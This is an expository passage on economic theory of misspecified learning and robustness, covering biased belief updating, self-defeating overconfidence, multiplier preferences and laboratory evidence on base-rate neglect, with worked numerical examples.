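$$\frac{\text{belief in A}}{\text{belief in B}}=\left(\frac{\text{prior of A}}{\text{prior of B}}\right)^{\alpha}\left(\frac{\text{probability of the draw under A}}{\text{probability of the draw under B}}\right)^{\beta}.$$

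Both parameters are 1 for a Bayesian. A subject who answers 60 per cent has a $\beta$ of about 0.48. As *Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating* (2024) explains, taking logarithms turns the rule into a linear regression, which researchers can use to estimate both parameters. The rule that Bervoets and colleagues favour, which psychologists have used since the 1960s, needs only one weight. The subject who answers 60 per cent has moved half the distance from her old belief to the Bayesian one, and a subject who answered 80 per cent would have moved one and a half times that distance.

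Such experiments are also a reason to think that some errors do not come from a wrong model. The experimenter tells the subject exactly how the urns work, so unless she disbelieves him, her model is correct and the mistake must be in how she uses it.

Assumed biases are also convenient. With diagnostic expectations, an economist can solve a model under rational expectations and then adjust the forecasts with $\theta$. The economist doesn't have to find beliefs and choices that support each other, which the saver example required.

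However, an estimate of the bias doesn't show what caused it. *Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating* notes that some statisticians recommend the rule with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta$ below 1 to guard against a wrong model. An economist who saw the same behaviour in an experiment would record it as an error.

### The saver under both assumptions

The saver overlooks that good business conditions coincide with her urge to spend. She has learned from her record to expect that investing 1 per cent more will raise her next income by 0.554 per cent, when the true figure is 0.6. An economist who favours assumed biases would call her a pessimist and fix her belief at 0.554. An economist who models her learning would derive the same belief from her failure to notice the link. The two models would describe her past behaviour equally well.

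Now the link changes. The table shows the long-run predictions of both economists, using the same numbers as before.

| Strength of the link | Assumed belief | Share invested, weak and strong urge | Learned belief | Share invested, weak and strong urge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as before) | 0.554 | 60%, 43% | 0.554 | 60%, 43% |
| 0.5 | 0.554 | 60%, 43% | 0.575 | 62%, 45% |
| 0 | 0.554 | 60%, 43% | 0.600 | 64%, 47% |
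| −1 | 0.554 | 60%, 43% | 0.634 | 67%, 50% |

When the link reverses, the learner's error changes sign, but a person assumed to be pessimistic still invests too little. Esponda and Pouzo use this reversal to contrast their approach with simply assuming that someone is over- or underconfident about returns.

The difference matters for policy. Suppose a government introduces an insurance scheme that halves the link without changing average conditions or the return on investment. The first economist forecasts no change in the share of income invested, while the second forecasts that it will eventually rise by about two percentage points. In 1976 Robert Lucas made a similar argument about economic forecasts in general, that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another because people's expectations also change.

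The two economists would also give different advice about an information campaign. Suppose the government tells savers that the true figure is 0.6. If a saver believes this but keeps learning from her own record, her estimate will gradually return to 0.554. To correct it permanently, the government would have to tell her about the link.

The assumed bias may still give the better forecast for several years after the reform. A saver with a long record from before the reform will change her mind slowly, and the learning model predicts only where she will end up. The first economist could also be right about the cause. If the saver is gloomy by temperament, she will stay pessimistic after the reform, which would be evidence for that explanation.

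### An assumed error that leads to another

Some models combine the two approaches, including the one behind Ghosh's example of overconfidence. In *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018) assume that a person overrates his ability and derive what this makes him believe about everything else.

In one of their examples, a worker's output before costs is the sum of his ability and effort, multiplied by an unknown return. Suppose effort costs half its square, so the best effort equals the return. His true ability and the true return are both 1, but he believes his ability is 2. If he starts with the correct belief about the return, he chooses the best effort, 1. His overconfidence has done him no harm so far, because the best effort does not depend on ability.

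He expects an output of 3 but produces 2, so he concludes that the return is only 2/3 and cuts his effort to 2/3. As in Ghosh's example, each cut makes him more pessimistic, until his belief $\varphi$ settles where he produces what he expects:

$$1+\varphi=(2+\varphi)\,\varphi,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \varphi=\frac{\sqrt5-1}{2}\approx0.618.$$

His effort is now also 0.618, and his output after costs is about 5 per cent lower than when he started. All of this loss comes from learning. If he could not have changed his effort, his estimate of the return would have stopped at 0.667, and his effort would have stayed at the right level.

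Heidhues and colleagues call such learning self-defeating. They prove that it occurs when the best action rises with the unknown factor but does not rise with ability, provided the person starts close enough to the best action. The damage can be many times the original error. They suggest the example of a politician who overrates his country's potential and has to decide how open its economy should be. Let performance be

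$$a+\varphi-L(e-\varphi),$$

where $a$ is the country's potential, $\varphi$ is the best degree of openness, $e$ is the openness he chooses and $L$ is the loss from a mismatch. Suppose that each unit of mismatch costs about 0.8 units of performance. The table shows where his belief about $\varphi$ ends up.

| His error about potential | Belief if openness stays at the right level | Belief if he adjusts openness | Performance lost if he adjusts |
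|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates it by 1 | 0.56 too low | 5 too low | 4 |
| Underrates it by 1 | 5 too high | 0.56 too high | 0.44 |

The overconfident politician blames poor results on openness and closes the economy. Closing it makes results worse, and he blames openness again. An underconfident politician gets better results than he expected and opens the economy too far, but the resulting losses make him less enthusiastic, which limits his error.

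The asymmetry is not always so favourable to the underconfident. In the first example, a worker who underrates his ability by a half ends up with an effort of 1.28, further from 1 than the 0.78 of a worker who overrates it by a half.

If each unit of mismatch did only 0.5 units of harm, the overconfident politician's belief would end up 2 too low instead of 5. His belief is further off when mismatch does more harm, because he has to become more pessimistic about openness to explain the extra harm he does. An economist who simply assumed he was hostile to trade would have no reason to expect this.

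Overconfidence can also be harmless. Suppose a team's output depends on a manager's effort and on the team's total ability, including his own. An overconfident manager will underrate his colleagues by exactly as much as he overrates himself, so he will be right about the total, which is all he needs to know to choose his effort.

Heidhues and colleagues assume overconfidence because it keeps the model simple and because psychologists have found that people are extremely reluctant to think less of themselves. They also consider a person who is initially unsure of his ability and learns about it from his own contribution to output, which he always overestimates. He becomes overconfident and ends up with the same belief about the outside world as someone assumed to be overconfident from the start. Learning produces his overconfidence, but only because the economist has assumed a bias in what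 he observes.

### Lasting errors with a correct model

Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, show that a person can become permanently overconfident even with a correctly specified model. Their decision maker knows that outcomes follow a straight line plus noise, but she does not know the line's intercept or slope. Her prior allows every possible value of both.

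In one of their examples, an advertiser runs a campaign of size $x$, which costs $x^2/2$ and produces average sales of $10+10x$. The best size is therefore 10, but she has to learn both the intercept and the slope of the sales function. In each period she chooses the size that looks best, which equals her current estimate of the slope.

Suppose she comes to believe her baseline sales are 19 and the slope is 9. She chooses a campaign of size 9 and expects sales of $19+81=100$. Her true average is $10+90$, which is also 100, so nothing surprises her. She credits too much of her sales to her own baseline and too little to advertising, which Heidhues and colleagues would call overconfidence. The mistake reduces her average profit only from 60 to 59.5. Many other beliefs are just as stable, because for any slope $b$, an intercept of $10+10b-b^2$ makes her forecast correct on average.

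To discover the error, she would have to vary the size of her campaigns. An observation adds to her knowledge of the slope only if the campaign differs in size from the average of her past ones. Yet she changes the size only when her estimate of the slope changes. Let $D_t$ be the gap between her next campaign and the past average, $V_t$ the precision of her knowledge of the slope and $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ the noise in her next sales figure. When she is close to settling,

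$$D_{t+1}\approx\left(1+\frac{\varepsilon_{t+1}}{V_t}\right)D_t.$$

The factor in brackets averages one, but repeatedly multiplying a number by such factors usually shrinks it. For example, a 50 per cent rise followed by a 50 per cent fall leaves three quarters of the original. The gap therefore tends to shrink, and a smaller gap gives her less information, which changes her estimate less and makes the next gap smaller still. Kaji and colleagues prove that the gaps shrink so fast that she collects only a finite amount of information about the slope in total, so she stops experimenting before she knows the slope.

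In a simulation, 2,000 advertisers started with the same prior, centred on the truth, and differed only in the random part of their sales. After 5,000 periods, 56 per cent were overconfident and 44 per cent underconfident, and their beliefs had almost stopped changing.

In this example, the advertiser fails with probability one to learn the slope, for almost every true intercept and slope. Since her model is correct, she could work this out before she starts. The general theorem applies when a person's action responds smoothly to her beliefs, including to changes in the estimated slope that leave her forecast at the current action unchanged. It covers rules of thumb and automated systems as well as people, but not someone who always aims for a fixed predicted outcome. Such a person may well learn the truth.

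*Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) shows that patient decision makers, who value information and experiment as much as is worthwhile, also end up with a wrong slope. This holds as long as they put less weight on each later period than on the one before. Near the end, another experiment would reduce their payoff very little, but the information would be worth even less. Outside data, a rival's actions or compulsory experiments could change the result.

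Misspecification is therefore sufficient but not necessary for many lasting biases, so an economist cannot conclude from a person's overconfidence that the person's model is wrong. One way to find out is to make the person vary her choices. If the advertiser had to alternate between campaigns of size 8 and size 12, she would eventually learn both numbers. Varying his effort would not correct the worker who is certain that his ability is 2. Given that belief, his output implies a return of 0.6 at an effort of 0.5 and 0.71 at an effort of 1.5, but he would average the two and continue to believe that his ability is 2.

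The explanations also imply different patterns of error across a group. Luck determines which way each advertiser errs, so errors in the two directions are almost equally common, but savers who overlook the same link all err in the same direction. A wrong model is therefore the better explanation when most people share a bias, unless they all started with similar mistaken beliefs.

### When an updating rule is equivalent to a wrong model

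Bohren and Hauser worked out when a person who updates her beliefs by a biased rule could be a Bayesian with a wrong model. They consider someone who receives a signal about an unknown state of the world. An *updating rule* specifies what she believes after each possible signal. A model specifies how likely she thinks each signal is in each state. The model represents the updating rule if applying Bayes' rule to the model gives the same beliefs as the updating rule after every signal.

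Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or bad, and an investor will receive a favourable, mixed or unfavourable report. A correct Bayesian would raise her belief that the project is good from 50 to 80 per cent after a favourable report, leave it at 50 after a mixed one and lower it to 20 after an unfavourable one. This investor overreacts, so her belief moves to 90, 50 or 10 per cent.

A model can represent an updating rule that meets a mild condition. With two states, at least one signal must raise the investor's belief and at least one must lower it. A rule that moved her to 90, 70 or 60 per cent would not meet this condition if every report raised her belief, because a Bayesian cannot expect all possible reports to be good news. The overreacting investor's rule meets the condition, but many different models fit it. The table shows two of them and how much she would value seeing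 the report under each, if the project gains 1 when it is good and loses 1 when it is bad.

| | Expects strong reports often | Expects strong reports rarely |
|---|---|---|
| Reports if the project is good (favourable, mixed, unfavourable) | 72%, 20%, 8% | 18%, 80%, 2% |
| Reports if the project is bad | 8%, 20%, 72% | 2%, 80%, 18% |
| Value she puts on the report | 0.32 | 0.08 |

Both investors hold the same beliefs after every report, but they make different decisions about whether to buy one. If half of all reports are mixed and the rest are equally divided, a report is worth 0.15 to either investor. The first would buy it at a price of 0.20 and lose money on average. The second would decline it even at 0.10, which is less than it is worth.

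The updating rule alone is therefore incomplete. Bohren and Hauser add a *belief forecast*, which describes the beliefs she expects to hold after the signal and how likely she thinks each one is. They prove that a model represents a rule and a forecast together if and only if two conditions hold:

- The average of the beliefs she expects to hold equals her present belief.
- She gives positive probability to exactly those beliefs that she can actually reach.

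There is then essentially only one such model. If each signal leads to a different belief, the probability of signal $z$ in state $i$ under this model is

$$\frac{h_i(z)\,\hat\rho(z)}{p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is her prior for the state, $h_i(z)$ is her belief in it after the signal and $\hat\rho(z)$ is the probability that she expects to end up with the beliefs that follow $z$. In the first column of the table, she expects a favourable report 40 per cent of the time, so the formula gives $0.9\times0.4/0.5$, or 72 per cent.

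The second condition excludes some natural cases. Suppose the investor overreacts but expects to judge the report correctly. She expects her belief to be 80, 50 or 20 per cent after reading it, but then reaches 90 or 10, which she had thought impossible, so no single model can represent her. If reports can take any value in a range, the beliefs she expects and the beliefs she reaches usually cover the same range, and the problem disappears.

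Firms can profit from people who misjudge their own future beliefs in this way. In the earlier version of the paper, *The Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification* (Bohren and Hauser, 2023), some entrepreneurs expect to interpret news about a project correctly but become too optimistic after receiving it. A lender attracts them with a low fee for opening a line of credit and charges a high interest rate because they will later borrow too much.

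An updating rule and a model that are equivalent for one signal can lead to different beliefs after many. Suppose a cautious person always moves halfway from her prior to the Bayesian belief. A model can represent how she updates on one signal, but its probabilities depend on her prior. Updating gives her a new prior, so she needs a new model for the next signal. The savers and sellers in the earlier examples, by contrast, keep the same model throughout.

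### Does a free choice of model explain too much?

Bohren and Hauser's result sharpens an old objection to misspecified learning. If almost any pattern of biased updating can be produced by a wrong model, and usually by many, then an economist can observe a bias and work backwards to a model that produces it. Saying that someone overreacts because she has the wrong model would then add nothing to saying that she overreacts. Nagel raises this kind of objection in complaining that Fuster and colleagues chose the number of lags to match stock prices.

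In their survey, Esponda and Pouzo describe discipline as the main value of their approach. An economist has to state the environment, what people observe and which model they use to interpret it, and then derive everything else from these assumptions. Readers can check each assumption, but the economist can still choose a model because it gives the desired answer.

A stronger reply is to limit the models that economists may use. One limit is Bohren and Hauser's requirement that a model be *introspection-proof*, which means that the person sees each signal as often as she expects. Even endless data on signals would then not make her suspicious. The overreacting investor can meet this requirement, because she may correctly expect half of the reports to be mixed and the rest to be equally divided. But the requirement rules out an investor with a constant bias towards optimism. Suppose the three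 reports move her to 90, 60 and 30 per cent. At the true frequencies, these beliefs average 60 per cent instead of her prior of 50, so any model that represents her must predict worse reports than she gets. For example, she might expect half of them to be unfavourable, when only a quarter are.

The requirement is therefore a real restriction, because it excludes a common bias. It may exclude too much, since some people are optimists, and Bohren and Hauser also consider weaker versions, such as requiring only that the average signal match her expectations. By contrast, when Molavi and colleagues limited complexity by allowing currency traders only one factor, the data determined the direction of the traders' errors at each horizon.

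Economists can also take a model that explains one bias and use it in another setting, where they are no longer free to adjust it. In *Overconfidence and Prejudice*, Heidhues, Koszegi and Strack (2025) apply their assumption about overconfidence to what people learn about social groups from their own and others' successes. They find that the average person thinks too well of his own group relative to others, and is most likely to have a low opinion of groups he competes with. Nobody chose the assumption to explain prejudice, so evidence for this pattern would support the assumption.

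The most direct test is to change the environment and see whether the bias changes as predicted. This would test the prediction that overconfident people make larger mistakes when mistakes cause larger losses, as well as Ghosh's predictions for dynamic problems. An economist who assumes a bias could fit it to each new case afterwards, but could not have predicted the change from the bias alone.

The same tests apply to diagnostic expectations, which are in one respect easier to refute. If $\theta$ is a fixed feature of human psychology, it should have about the same value for inflation, profits and interest rates. An economist who chooses a different wrong model for each of these variables makes much weaker predictions, even if she gives an account of learning for each model.

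## Wrong models and the preference for robustness

The people in the earlier examples trust their models. Esponda and Pouzo contrast them with the agents in Hansen and Sargent's work, who know that their models may be misspecified and guard against it. Someone who doubts her model may also invest less than an informed person would, but she does so deliberately.

### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

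*Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* (Hansen and Marinacci, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty, one of which is doubt about whether any model is right. An urn described by Daniel Ellsberg in 1961 helps separate them. It holds 90 balls, 30 of them red and the rest black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone who bets on red faces only *risk*, because she knows her chance of winning is one in three.

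If she bets on black, her chance could be anything from zero to two thirds. She has 61 possible models, one for each number of black balls, and she knows that one of them is right but not which. This is *ambiguity*. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability of black can justify both choices, since the first requires it to be below one third and the second above.

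*Misspecification* is the possibility that none of the 61 models is right. For example, someone may have added green balls, or the draw may not be random. A Bayesian's prior spreads all its probability over the 61 models, so it gives this possibility zero probability.

### The worst case, at a price

Hansen and Sargent's agent starts with a reference model $Q$. She also considers other probability laws $P$, but she takes them less seriously the further they are from $Q$. If $u(f)$ is her utility from action $f$, she values the action at

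$$V(f)=\min_P\Big\{E_P[u(f)]+\lambda\,KL(P\,\|\,Q)\Big\}$$

and chooses the action with the highest value. Economists call these *multiplier preferences*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence here measures how badly her reference model would fit if $P$ were true.

We can picture an opponent who sees the decision-maker's choice and then picks the probability law that hurts her most, subject to a penalty of $\lambda$ for each unit of divergence from her model. The opponent is only a device for finding the weak points of a plan, so she need not believe that anyone wishes her harm. If $\lambda$ is very large, the opponent barely departs from her model, and she in effect trusts it. The smaller $\lambda$ is, the more she fears that her model is wrong.

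To find the worst case, suppose outcome $i$ has probability $q_i$ under the reference model and gives utility $u_i$. Define a new law by

$$p^*_i=\frac{q_i\,e^{-u_i/\lambda}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_j q_j\,e^{-u_j/\lambda}.$$

Taking the logarithm of $p^*_i$ and substituting it into the agent's criterion gives, for any $P$,

$$E_P[u]+\lambda\,KL(P\,\|\,Q)=\lambda\,KL(P\,\|\,P^*)-\lambda\log Z .$$

Only the first term on the right depends on $P$. It is zero if $P=P^*$ and positive otherwise, so $P^*$ is the worst case and the action is worth $-\lambda\log Z$. $P^*$ is an *exponential tilt* of the reference model towards bad outcomes. If one outcome is worse than another by $\lambda$, the tilt multiplies its probability relative to the other by $e$, or about 2.7.

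Suppose she can bet a dollar on a fair coin at even odds, her utility is the number of dollars she wins, and $\lambda=4$. The tilt raises the probability of losing from 50 to 62 per cent. At that probability she would lose 24 cents on average. Adding the penalty of 12 cents makes the bet worth −12 cents to her, so she refuses it.

### An investor who holds back

An investor chooses a position $x$ in an asset. Her payoff is $xR-x^2/2$, where $R$ is the asset's return and $x^2/2$ is the cost of holding the position. Under her reference model, $R$ is normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 1. If she trusted the model, she would choose $x=1$.

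Tilting a normal law moves its mean but not its variance. In the worst case the mean return is $1-x/\lambda$, at a divergence of $(x/\lambda)^2/2$. Her criterion becomes

$$V(x)=x-\frac{x^2}{2}-\frac{x^2}{2\lambda},\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=4$, she takes a position of 0.8. The worst-case mean is also 0.8, so she acts exactly like an investor who trusts her model and believes the mean return is 0.8.

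If the mean under her reference model were −1, she would bet on a fall with a position of −0.8 and act as if the mean were −0.8. She would then fear that returns will be higher than her model predicts, because higher returns would hurt her. The distortion therefore changes sign with her position.

It can even make her bolder. Suppose the mean is 1 again, and she has also signed a contract that costs her $2R$. She now loses overall when returns are high, so she fears high returns. She acts as if the mean were 1.2 and raises her position to 1.2. Someone who trusted the model would still choose 1, because the contract does not change what another unit of the asset earns.

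A misspecified learner's error depends instead on what her model omits. Suppose another investor trusts her model but learns about returns only from price changes, overlooking dividends that average 0.2. Each investor takes a position equal to the mean return she acts on.

| Situation | Investor who doubts her model | Investor who overlooks dividends |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return of 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
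| Mean return of −1 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Mean return of 1, with the contract | 1.2 | 0.8 |

In the first case, nobody could tell them apart from their positions.

### How the two investors differ

A survey would distinguish the two investors. Asked for the mean return, the investor who overlooks dividends would answer 0.8. The doubting investor would probably give the figure from her reference model, 1, and add that she does not rely on it. For her, 0.8 is a possibility she guards against and may think unlikely.

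More data need not change either investor's position. The first investor's record will always lack dividends. The second may become more confident that 1 is the best estimate her model can give, but if her penalty stays at 4, she will still choose 0.8 however much data she gets.

That is hard to defend, because with so much data she could tell whether the mean was 1 or 0.8. A statistical test between the two picks the wrong one 16 per cent of the time after 100 observations, but 2 per cent of the time after 400. As Lanzani notes, some economists use such error rates to set the penalty. If the investor guarded only against laws that a test would miss 16 per cent of the time, her penalty would be 4 after 100 observations and 9 after 400, and her position would rise from 0.8 to 0.9. After 10,000 observations, her position would be 0.98.

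Higher stakes change only the doubting investor's position. If we multiply every payoff by $k$, she chooses $1/(1+k/\lambda)$, which is 0.5 when the stakes are four times as high. She invests less because a model error would now cost her more, while the penalty for considering one is the same. The investor who overlooks dividends stays at 0.8 because the multiplication does not change which position looks best to her.

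Whether a position of 0.8 is a mistake depends on how we judge the investor's doubts. If the mean return really is 1, she earns 0.48 on average instead of 0.50. If it is below 0.9, she earns more on average than she would by trusting her model. At a mean of 0.5, she earns 0.08 instead of nothing. The cost of 0.02 is therefore like an insurance premium. The other investor bears the same cost without choosing insurance, and she would gain from learning about the dividends. Telling the doubting investor that returns average 1 would not help, because her model already implies it.

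Macroeconomists who use multiplier preferences often assume that the reference model is correct. Their agents then give up some expected payoff to guard against an error they have not made. This assumption makes it easy to isolate the effect of caution, but it leaves out the errors Esponda and Pouzo study.

### What choices alone cannot show

Multiplier preferences can also look exactly like ordinary risk aversion. The value $-\lambda\log E_Q[e^{-u/\lambda}]$ ranks actions in the same order as the expected value of $-e^{-u/\lambda}$. An agent who trusts $Q$ completely but has this more risk-averse utility function would therefore make the same choices. In the investor's case, fear of misspecification lowers the value of a position by one eighth of the variance of its payoff, which is a textbook description of risk aversion.

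The table gives three explanations for a position of 0.8 and what each predicts if circumstances change.

| Change | Trusts a learned mean of 0.8 | Doubts her model | Dislikes risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Stakes four times as high | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Contract that costs $2R$ | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| She learns the true law for certain | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

An experimenter can test whether the investor trusts a wrong mean by changing the stakes or adding the contract. To distinguish doubt about her model from dislike of risk, the experimenter also needs to offer bets whose odds she knows and believes. If she takes risks readily on those bets but is cautious with the asset, she doubts her model.

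### Doubting several models at once

A decision maker often has several models and doubts them all, as when a government uses several climate models to choose a climate policy. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) derives a rule for such decisions from axioms. It calls the models she has substantive reasons to consider *structured*. She uses all other probability laws, called *unstructured*, only to test how fragile her choices are.

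They give her two rankings. The first is in her mind, and it places one option above another only if that option is better under every structured model, after allowing for errors in each. It leaves many pairs unranked, but she still has to choose, so the second ranking governs her behaviour. The *consistency* axiom requires her choices to follow the first ranking wherever it ranks the options. The *caution* axiom requires her to take a sure option over an uncertain one unless the first ranking favours the uncertain one.

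With some further axioms, she values each option by its worst result across the structured models. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures distance and $\mathcal Q$ is the set of structured models, her criterion is

$$V(f)=\min_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\;\min_P\Big\{E_P[u(f)]+\lambda\,KL(P\,\|\,Q)\Big\}.$$

Suppose the investor has two models, with mean returns of 1 and 0.5, and $\lambda$ is still 4. The best position is 0.8 under the first and 0.4 under the second. Under both models, she does better by raising any position below 0.4 and cutting any above 0.8. Between 0.4 and 0.8, a larger position is better under the first model but worse under the second, and caution leads her to choose 0.4. If she were sure that one of the models was right but did not know which, she would face only ambiguity and choose 0.5. The difference of 0.1 comes from her fear that both are wrong.

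The axioms also connect this fear to how choices change with the stakes. At the original stakes, the investor with a single model values a position of 0.8 at 0.40, so she prefers it to a sure 0.30. When the stakes are four times as high, she values the position at 0.64 and prefers the sure amount, which is now 1.20. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that if mixing an option with a sure amount could never cause such a reversal, she would choose the option with the best worst case among her structured models. She would then be averse to ambiguity but unconcerned about misspecification. Someone who treats bets with known odds in the usual way but becomes more cautious as the stakes rise therefore shows concern about misspecification.

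Adding a structured model can make the investor more or less cautious. In an earlier version, *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020), if the penalty stays the same, adding models never raises the value of the best available option. But a larger set may also reassure her that one of her models is right. With the single mean of 1 and a penalty of 4, her best position is worth 0.400 to her. If she added a model with a mean of 0.9 and became sure that one of the two was right, it would be worth 0.405.

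The theory is useful to people who know that their models are rough, but it does not specify how much they should fear being wrong. An investor with a penalty of 0.1 would take a position of only 0.09. Hansen and Marinacci warn that if we allow too many ways for a model to be wrong, we may find little of value to say about the decision. The economist thus has the same kind of freedom in choosing the penalty as in choosing the number of lags in a forecasting model.

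### Doubts that depend on how well the model fits

Lanzani ties the penalty to data. His agent updates by Bayes' rule within her set of structured models, values each action by the multiplier formula under each model, and averages the results using her current beliefs. Her concern, $1/\lambda$, depends on how well her best model explains the record compared with the best law in a much wider set. After $t$ periods it is

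$$\frac1\lambda=\frac{1}{c\,t}\,\log\frac{\text{highest likelihood in the wider set}}{\text{highest likelihood among her models}},$$

where a smaller $c$ makes her more sensitive to a poor fit. In the long run, her concern equals the divergence between the truth and her best-fitting model, divided by $c$. If her model is correct, the concern fades away, and the investor's position would rise from 0.8 to 1.

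The learner who settled on a 60 per cent chance of heads kept paying 55 cents for a ticket worth 50 cents on average, although she could have refused. Lanzani considers such losses a strong objection to agents who never doubt their models. The learner's best model has a divergence of 0.020 from the truth, so with $c=0.04$ her concern would settle at about 0.5. She would then value the ticket at slightly less than 55 cents and refuse it. She would still buy it at 45 cents, when it earns five cents on average.

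Lanzani proves that a rule of this form, with a small enough $c$, can meet two requirements together. The first is that the agent's average payoff never ends up noticeably below what she could have guaranteed herself. The second is that, if her models are nearly right, she does about as well as someone with a correct model, though even that person may miss opportunities by never trying them. No rule that reacts much more or much less strongly over time can meet both requirements in every decision problem.

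The same wrong model can nevertheless lead to reckless or extremely cautious behaviour, because people may react too little or too much to its poor fit. A lenient agent puts the poor fit down to chance, so her concern disappears. If her behaviour settles, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium, and she buys the ticket at 55 cents. A demanding agent expects even short records to match her model closely, an error that psychologists call belief in the law of small numbers. Her concern grows without limit, so she ends up considering only the worst outcome that her models allow and will not pay even a cent for the ticket.

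This approach suits a taxpayer who knows that the flat tax rate she assumes is a simplification. Suppose a worker can take a small job that pays 1, or a large one that pays 2 but requires effort she values at 0.4. The average tax rate is 25 per cent on the small job and 50 per cent on the large one, so the small job is worth 0.75 to her and the large one 0.6. If she trusts her flat-rate assumption and always takes the large job, she believes the rate is 50 per cent on both. She then thinks the small job would leave her only 0.5, so she keeps taking the large one.

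Now suppose that rates vary from year to year with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Because her model is rough, she allows for 14. She uses Lanzani's rule with $c=0.02$. If she always took the large job, her bills would vary less than she expected. This misfit would worry her enough that she would switch to the small job, which exposes her to less uncertainty about tax. There she would learn that the rate is 25 per cent, and she would want to return to the large job. If the shares of the two jobs settle, she takes the large one only about 9 per cent of the time. More than half of her remaining concern then arises because one flat rate does not fit both jobs.

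Any poor fit makes her doubt her model, even if it is unrelated to the error that causes her bias. If she had allowed for exactly the right variation in rates, a flat rate of 50 per cent would have fitted her bills from the large job perfectly, and she would have stayed in the wrong job without concern.

Lanzani cites a study by Alex Rees-Jones and Dmitry Taubinsky in which about 40 per cent of people held beliefs that matched a flat-rate shortcut, but 20 per cent fewer acted on it. People who doubt their own shortcut would behave this way, but the pattern alone does not show why they held back.

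Doubt can also make a bias worse. In Lanzani's version, the buyer who overlooks adverse selection sees quality and sellers' asking prices move together. Her model cannot explain this, so she begins to doubt it. The safest response is to offer nothing, because then she cannot lose. If she was already offering too little, her doubts push her offer further below the best one.

Doubts about its model can make a central bank alternate between conservative and aggressive policy. In Lanzani's example, the bank's model correctly describes how inflation affects unemployment but leaves out that an aggressive policy makes inflation more variable. While policy is conservative, the model fits well, so the bank gains confidence in it and tries the aggressive policy. Inflation then varies more than the model can explain, and the bank returns to the conservative policy. Policy can change even if the bank's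 estimates stay the same, because its trust in them rises and falls, whereas in Sargent's account of American inflation, the bank changed policy because its estimates moved.

His agents care only about the current period. A person who plans ahead would have the problem that her doubts may later change and lead her to abandon the plan.

### Players who distrust their conjectures

Players in a game may doubt their beliefs about each other. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Formenti (2026) studies large populations whose members meet at random and play the same game repeatedly. Each player has a set of conjectures about how others behave. In equilibrium, her action must be best when she allows for errors in these conjectures, and every conjecture must exactly predict the feedback she receives.

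Formenti's second condition is stricter than the requirement in Berk–Nash equilibrium that beliefs fit the evidence as well as the model allows. The monopolist who keeps underestimating his customers' sensitivity to price would not meet Formenti's condition, because he trusts a model that the evidence regularly contradicts. Formenti's players doubt their conjectures even though the evidence has never contradicted them.

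In one of Formenti's examples, the first player can take a safe payoff of ½ or gamble. The gamble pays 1 if the second player chooses left and nothing if she chooses right. The second player earns 1 if she chooses left against a gamble or right against the safe option, and nothing otherwise. Each player sees what the other did.

The game has a Nash equilibrium in which half of the first players gamble and half of the second players choose left. The gamble is then worth ½ on average, the same as the safe option. But suppose players fear that these frequencies are wrong, and the penalty for considering a different probability is the square of the change. In the worst case for a gambler, nobody chooses left. Her expected payoff is then 0, and adding the penalty of ¼ makes the gamble worth only ¼ to her. Every first player therefore prefers the safe option, and the equilibrium breaks down even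 though everyone's conjecture is correct.

Gambling is as attractive as the safe option only if three quarters of the second players choose left. The worst case lowers that share to one quarter at a penalty of ¼, so the gamble is worth ½. If half of the first players still gamble, the second players are also indifferent, so these shares form an equilibrium for players who fear misspecification. The first players' caution changes the second players' choices but not the share of first players who gamble.

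Formenti proves that such robust equilibria exist when the penalty varies continuously with the probabilities or is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the second case, every Nash equilibrium in which each player always takes the same action remains an equilibrium, however much the players fear that their models are wrong. If a player's conjecture gives one of her opponent's actions zero probability, any distribution that makes the action possible carries an infinite penalty, so she can fear that her probabilities are wrong, even badly, but not that her opponent will take an action she has ruled out.

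## Evidence from experiments and field data

The saver, the job seeker and the monopolist are hypothetical examples, so they cannot show whether real people keep a wrong model after years of experience. To test that, researchers need to know what people could have learned from their data, which is easiest in a laboratory, where researchers choose the process that generates the data.

### Two hundred rounds of feedback

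Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, studied whether prolonged feedback corrects a mistake that psychologists call *base-rate neglect*. A computer randomly picks one of 100 projects, of which 15 are successes and 85 are failures. It then tests the project, and the test is right 80 per cent of the time. On average, 12 of the 15 successes would test positive, and so would 17 of the 85 failures, so a project that tests positive has a 12 in 29, or 41 per cent, chance of being a success. Many people put the chance at 80 per cent because they consider only the accuracy of the test and forget that successes are rare.

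The participants were 128 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Half of them knew the share of successes and the accuracy of the test. The others could learn these only from results. Everyone faced the same problem for 200 rounds. After each round they saw whether the project had succeeded, and a list of past results stayed on the screen. Their answers did not affect the data, so the experiment matched the setting of Berk's theorem.

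In the first round, 56 per cent of the informed students neglected the base rate completely, and fewer than 5 per cent gave the right answer. The informed students' average answer after a positive test fell from 64 per cent in the first round to 54 per cent in the last. The uninformed students' average fell from 60 per cent, mostly the result of guessing, to 46 per cent, so the students who knew more at the start learned less. The difference came from those who began by neglecting the base rate, since the other informed students ended up about as close to the truth as the uninformed ones.

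A lack of data cannot explain this. A student would typically see 59 positive tests in 200 rounds, and a typical record of their outcomes is about a billion times as likely with a 41 per cent chance of success as with an 80 per cent chance. Most students also did not behave as if they had ruled out every other answer. Only 13 per cent neglected the base rate completely in both the first and last rounds, while many others moved part of the way towards the correct answer.

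Esponda and colleagues ran further versions of the experiment to find out what was holding the students back.

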